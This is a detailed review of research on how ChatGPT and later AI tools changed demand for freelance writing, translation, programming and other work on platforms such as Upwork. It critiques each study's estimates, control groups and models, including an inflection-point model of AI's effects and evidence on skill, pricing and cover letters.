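- 12 "substitutable" clusters, where someone without expertise could use a language model and get a result of similar quality. Nearly all are writing or translation.
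- 59 "complementary" clusters, where the work still needs an expert but a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Many are programming.
- 45 "unaffected" clusters, the control group, where a language model saves less time than that.

Like exposure scores, these labels don't account for demand, so a "complementary" cluster may still lose work. The researchers assigned them in 2024 with help from GPT-4o, whose labels matched their own on 93% of a test set. They considered only what ChatGPT could do at its launch, but by 2024 it was widely known which trades were complaining, and that may have influenced the labels.

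Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 0.28 log points, or 24%, relative to the unaffected ones, with an interval from about 10% to 37%. Much of the difference comes from growth in the control group, where posts rose by 17% after the launch. Substitutable posts themselves fell by 11%, because the change in log points is 0.16 minus 0.28, or −0.12. Teutloff and colleagues report a fall of 7% because they subtract one percentage from the other, which is not a valid way to combine them. The rest of the 24% is growth that writers and translators missed, assuming parallel trends, which is reasonable because the groups had moved together before the launch.

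The loss was concentrated in short jobs. Posts for substitutable projects of up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to the control group. The estimated declines were 13% for projects of three to nine weeks and 6% for those of 18 to 52 weeks, but neither is statistically significant.

Teutloff and colleagues also checked whether freelancers had left. The number of applicants per substitutable post rose by about 22% relative to the control group, while the total number of applicants hardly changed. Clients' stated budgets didn't change significantly. About as many people were competing for fewer jobs, which suggests that demand fell.

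Freelance work writing "About us" pages fell by 59%, writing for estate agents by 52%, translation between Western European languages by 23%, and blog writing, the largest affected cluster, by 20%. Complementary clusters did not change significantly as a group, though a few, such as chatbot development, grew strongly.

### Why the estimates run from 2% to 59%

The four studies look as if they disagree by a factor of almost thirty, but most of the gap comes from what they count.

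| Study | What it counts | Control group | Months after launch | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings per writer | Less affected occupations | 5 | Jobs −2% (about −14% by the calculation above), earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing, software and engineering | Data entry, audio, video | 8 | −21%, writing alone −30% |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts in 917 submarkets | 165 other submarkets | 9 | −20%, value of jobs −27% |
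| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts in 12 mostly writing and translation clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | 9 | −24%, single clusters up to −59% |

The 2% estimate is small mainly because it describes individual freelancers, most of whom were rarely working anyway. The same effect appears in Liu and colleagues' data from a single market. Among freelancers who had earned money before the launch, those who had bid only in treated submarkets lost about 11% of their monthly earnings relative to those who had bid only in control submarkets. The loss shrank to 2.3% when the sample included freelancers with no earlier earnings, who had no income to lose. Posts in the same market fell by 20%, so a loss of about 2% per person is compatible with a much larger drop in posted work.

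Some of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how many months of data each study used. Liu and colleagues estimated that posts in treated submarkets dropped by about 0.10 log points immediately and by another 0.05 each month. At that rate, the average drop over the first five months is about two-thirds of the average over nine. Hui and colleagues had five months of data, and losses on Upwork were still growing when their data ended.

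The platform Demirci and colleagues studied was also shrinking, while the one Teutloff and colleagues studied was growing. Average weekly writing posts fell by 39% on the first platform, and substitutable posts fell by 11% on the second. After each team subtracted the change in its control group, the estimated declines were 30% and 24%, so the control groups removed much of the difference between the platforms.

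The falls of more than 50% come from very narrow categories. Teutloff and colleagues warn that demand in some clusters may already have been changing before the launch, and that some of the 71 estimates will look large by chance. The most extreme of many noisy estimates are usually exaggerated. A weak housing market may also have reduced demand for writing for estate agents. Still, a short text about a company the client already knows well is an obvious use for a chatbot, so a large fall there is easy to believe.

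Liu and colleagues' treated group includes nearly everything on the platform except image work, so it mixes jobs ChatGPT could do in 2023 with jobs it could only help with.

The studies' findings on programming conflict. Demirci and colleagues found 21% fewer posts for software work, and Liu and colleagues' figures imply a fall of about 18% in mainly programming submarkets. Teutloff and colleagues put most programming in the complementary group, where the number of posts didn't change significantly on average, though clusters built around web languages such as JavaScript and HTML lost posts. Demirci and colleagues' estimate for software work shrinks to 11% with data entry as the control, so the true loss in the first nine months could be from a few per cent to a quarter.

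The evidence is much firmer for writing and translation. Job posts fell by roughly 20 to 30% relative to less affected work within eight or nine months of ChatGPT's launch, and the freelancers competing for them left more slowly.

### Did companies replace freelancers with AI for three cents on the dollar?

None of these four studies shows what a client did after it stopped posting jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. The data cover thousands of firms' payments to Upwork, Fiverr and five other freelance platforms, and to OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2021 to 2025.

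Freelance platforms' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a freelance platform in the spring of 2022 paid none in the spring of 2025.

The drop is large, but part of it would have happened without AI. Stevens included only firms that had bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some of these firms would have stopped within three years anyway, and the sample leaves out the new customers who would normally replace them. Freelance work's share of spending also falls when a firm grows and spends more on other things. Total spending on freelance platforms apparently started to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024, more than a year and a half after the launch.

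Stevens then estimates how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance work. He sorts firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the group that relied on freelancers most had cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the group that relied on them least. The share it spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens divides the change in AI spending by the change in freelance spending and concludes that $0.03 of AI replaced $1 of labour.

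The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives $0.05, and the saving of "20 to 25x" that Stevens reports implies $0.04 to $0.05. A more serious problem is that the estimate for the next group down is $0.30, ten times as much, and is statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens suggests that the true value lies between the two.

Even that range assumes that AI caused the whole fall in freelance spending, which is unlikely given how he sorts firms. Suppose a company normally spends 10% of its money on freelancers but spent 80% in the spring of 2022, when it was paying for a new website. It goes into the top group. By 2025 the website is finished and the share is back to 10%, a fall of 70 points that has nothing to do with AI. If the company has also bought a few ChatGPT subscriptions by then, as many firms have, the calculation treats them as a very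 cheap replacement for web designers. If falls like this account for 10 of the 15 points, the ratio rises from $0.05 to $0.16.

The top group's freelance share seems to have started falling about a year before the launch, since it was significantly higher in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens acknowledges this possible earlier trend but argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted. He also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November and counts every quarter from July 2022 as "after". The wrong date makes little difference to the 2025 figures, because they are compared with early 2022 either way, but he attributes to ChatGPT some of the decline that happened in the second half of 2022 before its release.

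A more convincing test would sort the same firms by the share of their spending that went to something a chatbot can't replace, such as office furniture, and measure how fast that share returned to normal. The fall in freelance spending beyond that would be a better estimate of AI's effect.

The AI side of the ratio is probably too low as well. It leaves out what firms paid Google, Microsoft and Meta for AI, and the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting drafts. Stevens notes that it also omits the cost of computing infrastructure and extra engineers. A firm that began paying a freelancer directly would also appear to have cut its spending on labour.

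Across all the firms, by contrast, the freelance share fell by 0.52 percentage points while the AI share rose by 2.85, so AI spending grew by about $5.50 for every dollar that freelance platforms lost. Most of that money must have gone on things these companies never bought from freelancers, so the $5.50 is no better a measure of the price of replacing a writer than the $0.03 is.

Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences, and outsiders can't check the company's private data. But unlike the platform studies, his records show the same firms moving from freelance platforms to AI companies. Firms that had relied more on freelancers later spent a larger share of their money on AI, although young technology companies may simply do a lot of both.

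The payments data also run two years longer than any of the platform studies. Among firms that were already hiring freelancers in early 2022, spending was still falling in the third quarter of 2025, although Liu and colleagues had thought the market might partly recover once freelancers and clients adjusted.

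## Which freelance work grew, and why?

Some kinds of freelance work grew after ChatGPT launched, while writing and translation shrank. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that translators on a large freelance platform lost jobs and income while web developers gained both. They proposed a single model to explain the two results.

They used the platform's public work histories, which list every job a freelancer has accepted and what it paid. They added up each person's jobs and earnings by month for May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 because of the holidays and the launch. Their control group was freelance construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could do little to help with at the time. They matched each translator and each web developer to a construction designer with similar experience, prices and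 client ratings. The matched samples contain 2,276 people for translation and 3,139 for web development.

Relative to construction designers, the control group, translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Neither group had been diverging from the control group in the six months before the launch. The translators' losses grew during 2023, especially after March, while the developers' gains appeared immediately and stayed about the same size.

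The 66.5% is too large to take literally because, like Hui and colleagues' estimates for writers, it includes the many months in which a person had no work. Zero has no logarithm, so Qiao and colleagues must have added something to each figure, probably 1. With 1 added, a developer who goes from no work to one $600 job, about the typical price in the sample, moves from 0 to 6.4 on the log scale. If 8 in every 100 developers make that move, the average rises by 0.51 log points, which is the published estimate for earnings.

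The published estimate for jobs, 0.062, reflects the same change. Going from no jobs to one adds 0.69, so about 9 developers in 100 made that move. Developers in the wider sample averaged 0.4 jobs a month, so 8 or 9 extra jobs per 100 people is a rise of about a fifth. Earnings probably rose by a similar amount. Two other methods, one allowing each market its own trend and one using a synthetic control, give effects in the same direction, but the changes in jobs are about a third to two-fifths smaller.

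### The inflection-point model

In the model, AI can complete a share *a* of the tasks in a job, which has two opposite effects on a freelancer. The job takes less time and effort, (1 − *a*)*c* instead of *c*. But some clients use AI instead of hiring a freelancer, so demand, S(*a*), falls as *a* rises. The price of a job is S(*a*) minus *b* times the total number of jobs that freelancers supply, where *b* measures how quickly extra supply lowers the price.

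Each of *n* identical freelancers chooses how many jobs to take on, given how many the others take on. Economists call this Cournot competition. Qiao, Rui and Xiong, in *AI and Freelancers*, an earlier conference version of the paper, work out how many jobs each one ends up with:

$$q^* = \frac{S(a)-(1-a)c}{(n+1)\,b}$$

When AI improves slightly, that number changes at the rate

$$\frac{dq^*}{da} = \frac{S'(a)+c}{(n+1)\,b}$$

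S′(*a*) is the slope of the demand curve S, and it is negative because AI takes clients away. Better AI gives each freelancer more jobs as long as the cost it saves, *c*, is larger than the demand it removes, −S′(*a*). The inflection point is where the two are equal. Beyond it, every improvement in AI reduces each freelancer's number of jobs and profit.

In an invented example with 9 freelancers, *c* = 60, *b* = 1, and S(*a*) = 100 − 80*a*², the inflection point is 37.5%.

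| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Revenue per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 64.0 | 256 | 16 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 58.5 | 265 | 20 |
| 37.5% | 5.1 | 42.6 | 218 | 26 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 19.0 | 76 | 16 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |

Revenue peaks at about 10%, long before the number of jobs does, because the price falls at every step. So freelancers' earnings can start to fall before AI reaches the inflection point, but their number of jobs falls only after it. Because the price keeps falling, earnings also can never grow by a larger percentage than the number of jobs. The published results for web developers, 66.5% more earnings from 6.4% more jobs, would therefore contradict the model. The contradiction largely disappears if both figures come from 8 or 9 more developers in 100 finding a job.

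In the model, freelancers gain first and lose later because of how Qiao and colleagues define S(*a*). They assume that clients leave slowly at first and faster as AI improves, because users recommend it to one another, know-how spreads and companies build specialised tools. If the clients most willing to use AI left as soon as a free chatbot appeared, and the rest preferred a person, freelancers could lose work first and regain some later. The model also fixes the number of freelancers, so newcomers can't enter and reduce the gains.

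Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't predict where an occupation's inflection point lies. By definition, a market is below the point if it gains work and above it if it loses work, so they needed a second improvement in AI to test the model.

### Eleven other markets

The researchers repeated the analysis for eleven more kinds of freelance work, with construction designers as the control group. For these markets they could also count all the jobs filled each week. They couldn't do this for translation and web development, which have too many freelancers for the platform's limits on data retrieval. The table shows seven of the eleven, with coefficients converted to percentages.

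| Market | Jobs per freelancer | Earnings per freelancer | Filled jobs in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business writing | −8% | −32% | −24% |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −7% | −15% (not significant) | −18% |
| Game design and development | +10% | +76% | +17% |
| Data mining and management | +17% | +145% | +23% |
| Project management | +11% | +100% | +29% |
| Marketing and brand strategy | +21% | +249% | +6% |
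| Photography | +24% | +177% | +29% |

The other four, in corporate law, financial planning, information security and the management of online communities, also gained. The final column is the most reliable, because it counts jobs across a market and contains few or no zeros. The earnings column has the problem described above. Marketing freelancers are very unlikely to have earned three and a half times as much from a market with 6% more jobs.

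The photography result is a reason to doubt the control group, construction design. The first version of ChatGPT could not take photographs or make pictures, yet photographers gained more than almost anyone else. If ChatGPT had no effect on them, the 29% rise in filled photography jobs would mean that construction design was shrinking for unrelated reasons, such as a weak property market. The comparison would then make every other market look better than it was.

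The results change if we use photography as the control group instead. Filled jobs rose by 0.251 log points in photography and 0.158 in game development, so game development fell by 9% relative to photography. By the same comparison, data work fell by 4% and writing by 41%. Photography may be a poor control too, since demand for it could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. But whether freelance coding appears to have gained or lost depends on which of the two markets ChatGPT did not affect.

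Qiao and colleagues then treated the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as the second improvement in AI. In their model, a market that has passed its inflection point can't recover when AI improves further. Across all 13 markets, they estimated one effect for the launch and an additional one for GPT-4:

- Translation, writing and language tutoring lost jobs both times.
- Web development, game development, project management, data work, marketing and photography gained both times, although web development gained almost nothing the second time.
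- Information security, financial planning, corporate law and community management gained at the launch and slipped back after GPT-4.

As the model predicts, no market lost work and then gained it. But only the three markets that lost work at the launch could have contradicted the model. If the second change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would lose work again one time in eight. Four markets gained work and then lost it, but the reversals in law and community management are not statistically significant, and the other two are significant only at the 10% level. The further losses in writing and translation could also have come from clients slowly getting used to the original ChatGPT rather than from GPT-4.

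### Did programmers gain or lose?

Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained work, which conflicts with the 21% fall in software job posts that Demirci and colleagues measured. Qiao's team counted the jobs that individual freelancers accepted, whereas Demirci's team counted the jobs that clients posted.

Developers could have gained jobs even as posts fell. Clients on Demirci and colleagues' platform filled as few as a quarter of their posts. If that share rose from 25% to 34%, the same developers could each get 6.4% more jobs from 21% fewer posts. Developers could also have gained if many of their competitors had left.

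However, other evidence makes both explanations unlikely. In Liu and colleagues' exposed submarkets, many of them for programming, the value of completed jobs fell along with the number of posts. Bids per job rose on both teams' platforms, so freelancers were not leaving faster than the work was disappearing. Qiao and colleagues' own weekly counts also point to an increase in game development and data work, and these are market totals, like the number of posts, not individual incomes.

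The choice of control group explains the conflict better. The fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues estimated shrank to 11% when data entry was the only control. The studies may also cover different platforms. Because data retrieval was limited, Qiao and colleagues probably sampled whichever web developers the site's search returned. If the search favours people who have recently found work, the sample would exaggerate the developers' gains and understate the translators' losses.

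Qiao and colleagues also compared web developers with one another, which avoids the control-group problem. Developers in the United States gained about 10% more jobs than developers elsewhere, while translators' losses did not depend on where they lived. The researchers suggest that Americans had easier access to ChatGPT and knew it better. If so, using it helped developers win work, though American clients may also have become more likely to hire locally. It remains unclear whether programmers as a group gained in 2023. The most accurate estimate is probably from Teutloff and colleagues, who found no significant average change in the group containing most programming.

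### Had AI already replaced translators?

Good machine translation was free for six years before ChatGPT. In late 2016 Google replaced its phrase-by-phrase system with a neural network that translates whole sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors on several language pairs, and quality close to that of average bilingual people on some tests.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2024), in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, used Google's switch to a new translation system as an earlier natural experiment on a large freelance platform. The number of translation jobs fell, both across the market and for individual translators. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, an earlier summary of what appears to be the same project, reports that the drop was in the languages the new system covered.

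The journal version, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, compares Google's system with ChatGPT in the same market, using transactions from 2016–17 and 2022–23. It separates ordinary translation from transcreation, the rewriting of a text such as an advertising slogan to suit another culture. Google's system reduced demand for ordinary translation and had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and the reductions were substantially larger.

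In the inflection-point model, ordinary translation had passed its inflection point by 2017, because better AI was already reducing the number of jobs. Transcreation passed its inflection point only with ChatGPT. Translation therefore includes at least two kinds of work with different inflection points, and freelancers who moved into transcreation after 2016 because machines couldn't do it were safe for only about six years.

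Employment data also suggest that machine translation was already replacing translators before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app, and found lower translator employment where people used it more. In Qiao and colleagues' data, translators kept pace with construction designers from May to October 2022, but six months is too short to reveal a slow decline.

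Differences between languages also suggest that ChatGPT added something to the earlier tools. Teutloff and colleagues found that freelance translation between Western European languages, which language models handle best, lost more work than translation involving Arabic or Hebrew. Clients who wanted only a rough translation could already use Google Translate in 2022. ChatGPT could also follow instructions about tone and audience, which clients had still been paying people to do.

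### Jobs building AI

Two of the clusters that grew most in Teutloff and colleagues' data involve building AI products. Relative to the unaffected clusters, posts for developing AI-powered chatbots rose by 179%. Posts for machine-learning programming rose by 24% according to the paper's abstract and 29% according to its results section. Lead generation, the search for potential customers, also grew.

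Machine learning was already a popular skill before 2022, so part of its rise could be an older trend. An older trend is less likely to explain most of the increase in chatbot work, because that work tripled within nine months and ChatGPT had just shown businesses what a chatbot could do.

The new jobs were probably few compared with the lost ones. Teutloff and colleagues do not give the size of the chatbot cluster in the text. If it had 185 job posts a week, the median for the clusters they call complementary, a 179% increase would add about 330 a week. The 12 substitutable clusters averaged 402 posts a week each, or about 4,800 in total, so a 24% loss is more than 1,100 a week. Freelance writers also can't easily become chatbot developers.

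AI complements chatbot developers, but they gained for a different reason than the brochure writers in the earlier example. AI did part of the brochure writers' work, and cheaper brochures brought in more orders. Chatbot developers gained because clients wanted a product that had barely existed before, and they would have gained even if AI had not helped them write any code.

The growth in this study came mostly from new demand for AI products, rather than from programmers doing their work faster and more cheaply. Faster, cheaper work should have increased posts in ordinary programming clusters too, but the clusters for web languages were among the programming clusters that lost most. Posts in Teutloff and colleagues' complementary clusters, where a language model greatly speeds up an expert's work, fell by a statistically insignificant 5% relative to the control group. The demand for AI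 products may not last, since a company that has installed its chatbot needs fewer developers to maintain it, and later AI systems can do more of the installation.

### Upwork and ChatGPT compared

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, adds three further years of data. It compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. Both companies have a stake in the results, since OpenAI sells the tool that might replace freelancers and Upwork earns its money when clients hire them. The data are private, and the researchers call their results descriptive, not causal.

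Researchers used a language model to sort more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but 1.3% of Upwork's posts in the first half of 2026. Video and animation made up 1.0% of conversations and 10.0% of posts. For each of 63 categories, the researchers calculated "ChatGPT intensity" by dividing its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. They then checked whether the category's share of posts had risen or fallen by late 2025.

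In 43 of the 63 categories (68%), either intensity was high and the share of posts fell, or intensity was low and the share rose. If intensity and the change in share were unrelated and each result were equally likely, one would expect about 32 categories to fit this pattern. Six categories had high intensity but a growing share, and 14 had low intensity but a shrinking one.

The way the researchers calculated intensity makes this pattern harder to find, which strengthens the evidence for it. A category that happened to have unusually few posts in early 2023 would show both a high intensity and a growing share once posts returned to normal. That would push the two measures in the same direction, but they usually moved in opposite directions.

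The comparison begins in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, so it misses the first losses. It also measures each category's share of posts, and the total number of posts was falling. Content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, so posts overall must have fallen too. A category whose share rose may therefore still have had fewer posts than before.

Web development is now one of the exceptions. Its share of posts fell by 2.0 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than any other category's, though web development made up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. The conversation sample covers only ordinary consumer accounts, so it probably misses much of the coding that people now do with specialised AI tools. The fall would fit an occupation that gained from AI in 2023 and later passed its inflection point.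 However, mobile app development gained 2.3 points over the same period, and language models can write both apps and websites, so part of the fall may come from clients switching from websites to apps.

### Bigger projects, new combinations

Chin and colleagues also found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. They counted a post as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted someone to improve what an AI produced.

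On hourly contracts, AI-related jobs took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, at rates only about 1.5% higher. Together these imply about 43% more spending, not far from the 52% for fixed budgets, and most of the increase came from the extra hours. AI may have encouraged more ambitious projects, but the comparison can't rule out that companies asking for AI work are richer or more technical than other clients in the same category. Chin and colleagues also mention earlier Upwork research in which small tasks done with AI became more common but paid less.

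Clients also shifted from hiring people to build AI toward hiring people to use it as one step in making something else. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related posts in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025, while video production, marketing automation and social-media campaigns gained share. The newer work is closer to the first kind of complementarity, in which AI does part of a person's work.

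AI could also change which tasks clients give to the same person. Dividing a project among specialists lets people do what they are best at, but someone must explain the project to all of them and fit the pieces together. If AI makes an editor competent at animation, one person can do both jobs and the client no longer has to coordinate two people.

To look for such changes, Chin and colleagues grouped the work in each post into standard tasks and listed every pair of tasks in the same post. They called a pair uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. On average, uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in other posts. AI-related posts averaged only slightly more tasks (3.35, compared with 3.19).

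Much of that difference comes from the definition. An AI-related post is likely to contain a task such as generating video with AI, which few clients had combined with anything before 2022. In the report's appendix, only 3.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts were uncommon when neither task was specific to AI, or 2.2% under a second definition of an AI task. Both figures are close to the 2.4% for other posts, though the two calculations weight posts slightly differently. The new combinations are therefore mostly an AI task added to familiar work, such as AI-generated video with conventional editing and motion graphics. There is little sign in the data that clients have begun to combine traditional jobs with one another.

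## Did skill and experience protect freelancers?

In several controlled experiments, AI helped the least experienced workers most. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites evidence that an AI assistant made customer-support agents 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains among newer staff. Teutloff and colleagues cite a trial of GitHub Copilot in which less experienced programmers gained most. But Hui and colleagues found that highly rated writers on Upwork lost at least as much work as other writers.

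These findings are compatible because the experiments measured each worker's output separately, while clients choose between workers. Suppose a client values each point of quality at $10. A strong writer delivers 9 points for $60 and a weaker one delivers 5 points for $25. The client is $30 better off with the strong writer and $25 better off with the weaker one, so they hire the strong writer. Now suppose ChatGPT raises the strong writer to 9.5 points and the weaker one to 8. At the same prices, the client is $35 better off with the strong writer and $55 better off with the weaker one. The strong writer does better work than before but must charge less than $40 to win the job back. If the client can get 7 points from ChatGPT alone for free, they are $70 better off and hire neither writer.

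### Six measures of quality on Upwork

Hui and colleagues couldn't observe freelancers' quality directly, so they used six proxies. Three describe a freelancer's record on Upwork when ChatGPT launched: the number of past jobs, past income, and the average skill level clients had asked for in those jobs. The other three come from the freelancer's public profile in April 2023: the "Top Rated" badge, the success rate and the hourly rate.

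On all six measures of skill and experience, writers who scored higher lost more jobs, and the difference was statistically significant for all except the number of past jobs. Relative to the control group, writers with a badge lost about 4% of their monthly jobs and 13% of their earnings, while those without one lost 1.7% and about 5%. After the release of the image generators, designers with a higher past income, skill level or success rate also lost more jobs, but a badge or a high hourly rate made no significant difference.

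The evidence that the best writers lost more than others is weaker than it appears from these figures. As with the average effects, the calculation includes many months in which a freelancer had no work. If badge holders normally start a job in 30% of months and other writers in 12%, and both groups lose a tenth of their work, the badge holders' share falls by 3 percentage points and the others' by 1.2. The same proportional loss then looks 2.5 times as large for badge holders, close to the published ratio of about 2.4 for jobs. The results therefore show that a good record did not protect writers, but not that it left them worse off.

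Past income also had a much smaller effect than Hui and colleagues describe. They write that each extra 1% of past income goes with a further 0.5% fall in jobs. But both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate means that jobs fell only about 1.2% further for a writer with ten times the past income.

They offer three explanations for the larger losses among top freelancers. Top freelancers may do kinds of work that AI replaces more easily, weaker freelancers may have been quicker to use AI, and top freelancers did not cut their higher prices much when a cheap alternative appeared. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include job posts or show who used AI.

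### Did clients stop asking for beginners?

On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, clients state whether they want an inexpensive novice, an intermediate freelancer, or a more expensive veteran. They ask for the intermediate level in about 60% of posts and for a novice in only about 10%.

The table shows their estimates converted to percentages. The first three columns of figures show how posts changed after the launch in each type of work, and the last two show the changes relative to unaffected work.

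| Level requested | Unaffected work | Work AI can replace | Work AI complements | Replaceable, relative | Complemented, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +11% | +14% | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | +14% | −14% | +11% | −24% | −3% |
| Veteran | +19% | −12% | +14% | −26% | −4% |

Teutloff and colleagues conclude that demand for novice freelancers fell in work they call complementary to AI, such as programming, and that freelancing is moving towards specialised expertise. They suggest that companies' junior staff now use AI to do work that used to go to novice freelancers.

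Posts for novice programmers rose by 14%, as much as posts for veterans did. The statistically significant 15% fall is relative to the control group, where posts for novices rose by 34%. Whether ChatGPT reduced demand for novice programmers therefore depends on whether programming would have seen a similar rise without it, and nothing in the data explains the control group's rise.

In writing and translation, the relative fall was a little larger for veterans (26%) than for novices (17%). The difference is well within the margin of error, though it would fit a shift away from experts where AI can do the job. Clients' requests also don't show whom they hired, since beginners can apply for any job.

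### Price against credentials

If AI makes weaker freelancers' work more like that of the best, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good one. Economists call this the commoditisation of labour: workers become more interchangeable to buyers, as bags of sugar are, and price matters more. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for it on Upwork, using 49,610 workers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They proceeded in four steps:

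1. They divided each profile into four blocks: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, past employers and portfolio), reputation (earlier contracts, client feedback and badges) and price (the posted hourly rate). A language model turned the text in the first three into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts.
2. For each quarter, they used the four blocks to predict how many contracts each worker won.
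3. They repeated the prediction with every combination of blocks. A block's contribution is the average amount by which adding it raises or lowers the prediction for a particular worker.
4. They used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after the launch in job categories with higher and lower exposure scores. Translation had the highest score.

Relative to a category with no exposure, the combined contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Both effects grew over time, to a 10.1% fall and a 1.8% rise in the year to March 2026, the last in the data.

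Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as clients giving less weight to skill and more to price, but the 7.8% is weak evidence for that. The four contributions must add up to each worker's predicted demand, and contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work, so the contributions had to fall by about that much in total, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. The profile text also indicates a worker's trade. The worker with the most similar self-description belonged to the same broad category 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs. If clients judged translators exactly as before but ordered fewer translations, the word "translator" would start to predict less work, and the contribution of all three text blocks would fall.

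Price doesn't identify a trade as directly, so the rise in its contribution is more interesting. But the main model estimates a single relationship between price and demand for the whole market each quarter. If translators charge less than average and that relationship weakened everywhere, the contribution of price would also rise for translators. Two other models, more flexible or differently tuned, gave similar estimates, but they measure contributions in the same way.

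In a second, more direct test of whether strong workers lost their advantage, Siddiq and Zhang split workers into halves by how much the three text blocks had raised their predicted demand before the launch. The gap in contracts between the halves narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the final year. They then split workers by hourly rate. Demand shifted towards the cheaper half by 3.2%, which is not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 7.9% in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have shifted towards the more expensive half.

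These gaps share the weakness of Hui and colleagues' results. Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. On that scale, a worker who goes from 10 contracts a quarter to 8, a fall of a fifth, drops by 0.20. A worker who averages one contract every five quarters and also loses a fifth of that work drops by only about 0.03. An equal proportional fall would therefore narrow the measured gap between busy and less busy workers.

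These results could also be due to chance. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times, 17% of the shuffles gave a change in the skill gap at least as large as the real one in the final year, and 12% did so for price. Only 0.5% did so for both. The combined pattern is suggestive, but neither result is convincing alone.

### One snapshot of the profiles

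Siddiq and Zhang downloaded the profiles only once, in March 2026, and used them to explain hiring as far back as 2021. Their data, like Hui and colleagues', therefore omit people who had already closed their accounts. If experts and beginners left at different rates, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

Workers may also have rewritten their profiles or changed their rates. A writer who cut her rate from $60 to $30 in 2024 and then found more work would count as a cheap writer throughout, so her recovery would look like demand moving to cheaper writers. Siddiq and Zhang checked for rate changes using the rates paid on hourly contracts. These typically varied by about $8 around a worker's own average, while posted rates varied by about $46 between workers, so most people probably kept roughly the same place in the price ranking. The check excludes fixed-price jobs, which were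 61% of contracts. Reputation is less of a problem because they rebuilt it for each quarter from earlier contracts and feedback.

As in the study of American art occupations, the comparison group may include people who lost work to image generators, because graphic design has an exposure score of zero. Their losses would make the losses in writing and translation look smaller than they were.

### Cover letters stopped identifying good workers

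Clients also see the proposal a freelancer writes for each job, which Siddiq and Zhang could not. Before ChatGPT, a carefully tailored proposal took time. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, such effort is informative if it is easier for able people than for others, because only able people will find it worthwhile. A client can then learn something about a freelancer's ability from the proposal, even if the job involves no writing.

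Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large freelance platform. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers had put more effort into the better-tailored proposals, and that effort predicted whether they completed the job successfully.

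After ChatGPT's launch, clients' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. In April 2023 the platform added a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Among proposals written with it, the better-tailored ones came from freelancers who had spent less time on them.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models, and then simulated hiring without cover letters. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Able freelancers lose in the model because their costs are slightly higher, which makes it hard to win on price alone, and because public information such as ratings explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

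These results describe a hypothetical market in which clients learn nothing from letters and everything else stays the same, not actual hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that clients on the same platform compensated for less informative letters by giving more weight to past work on the site. They found no change in overall hiring or wages over the six months they observed.

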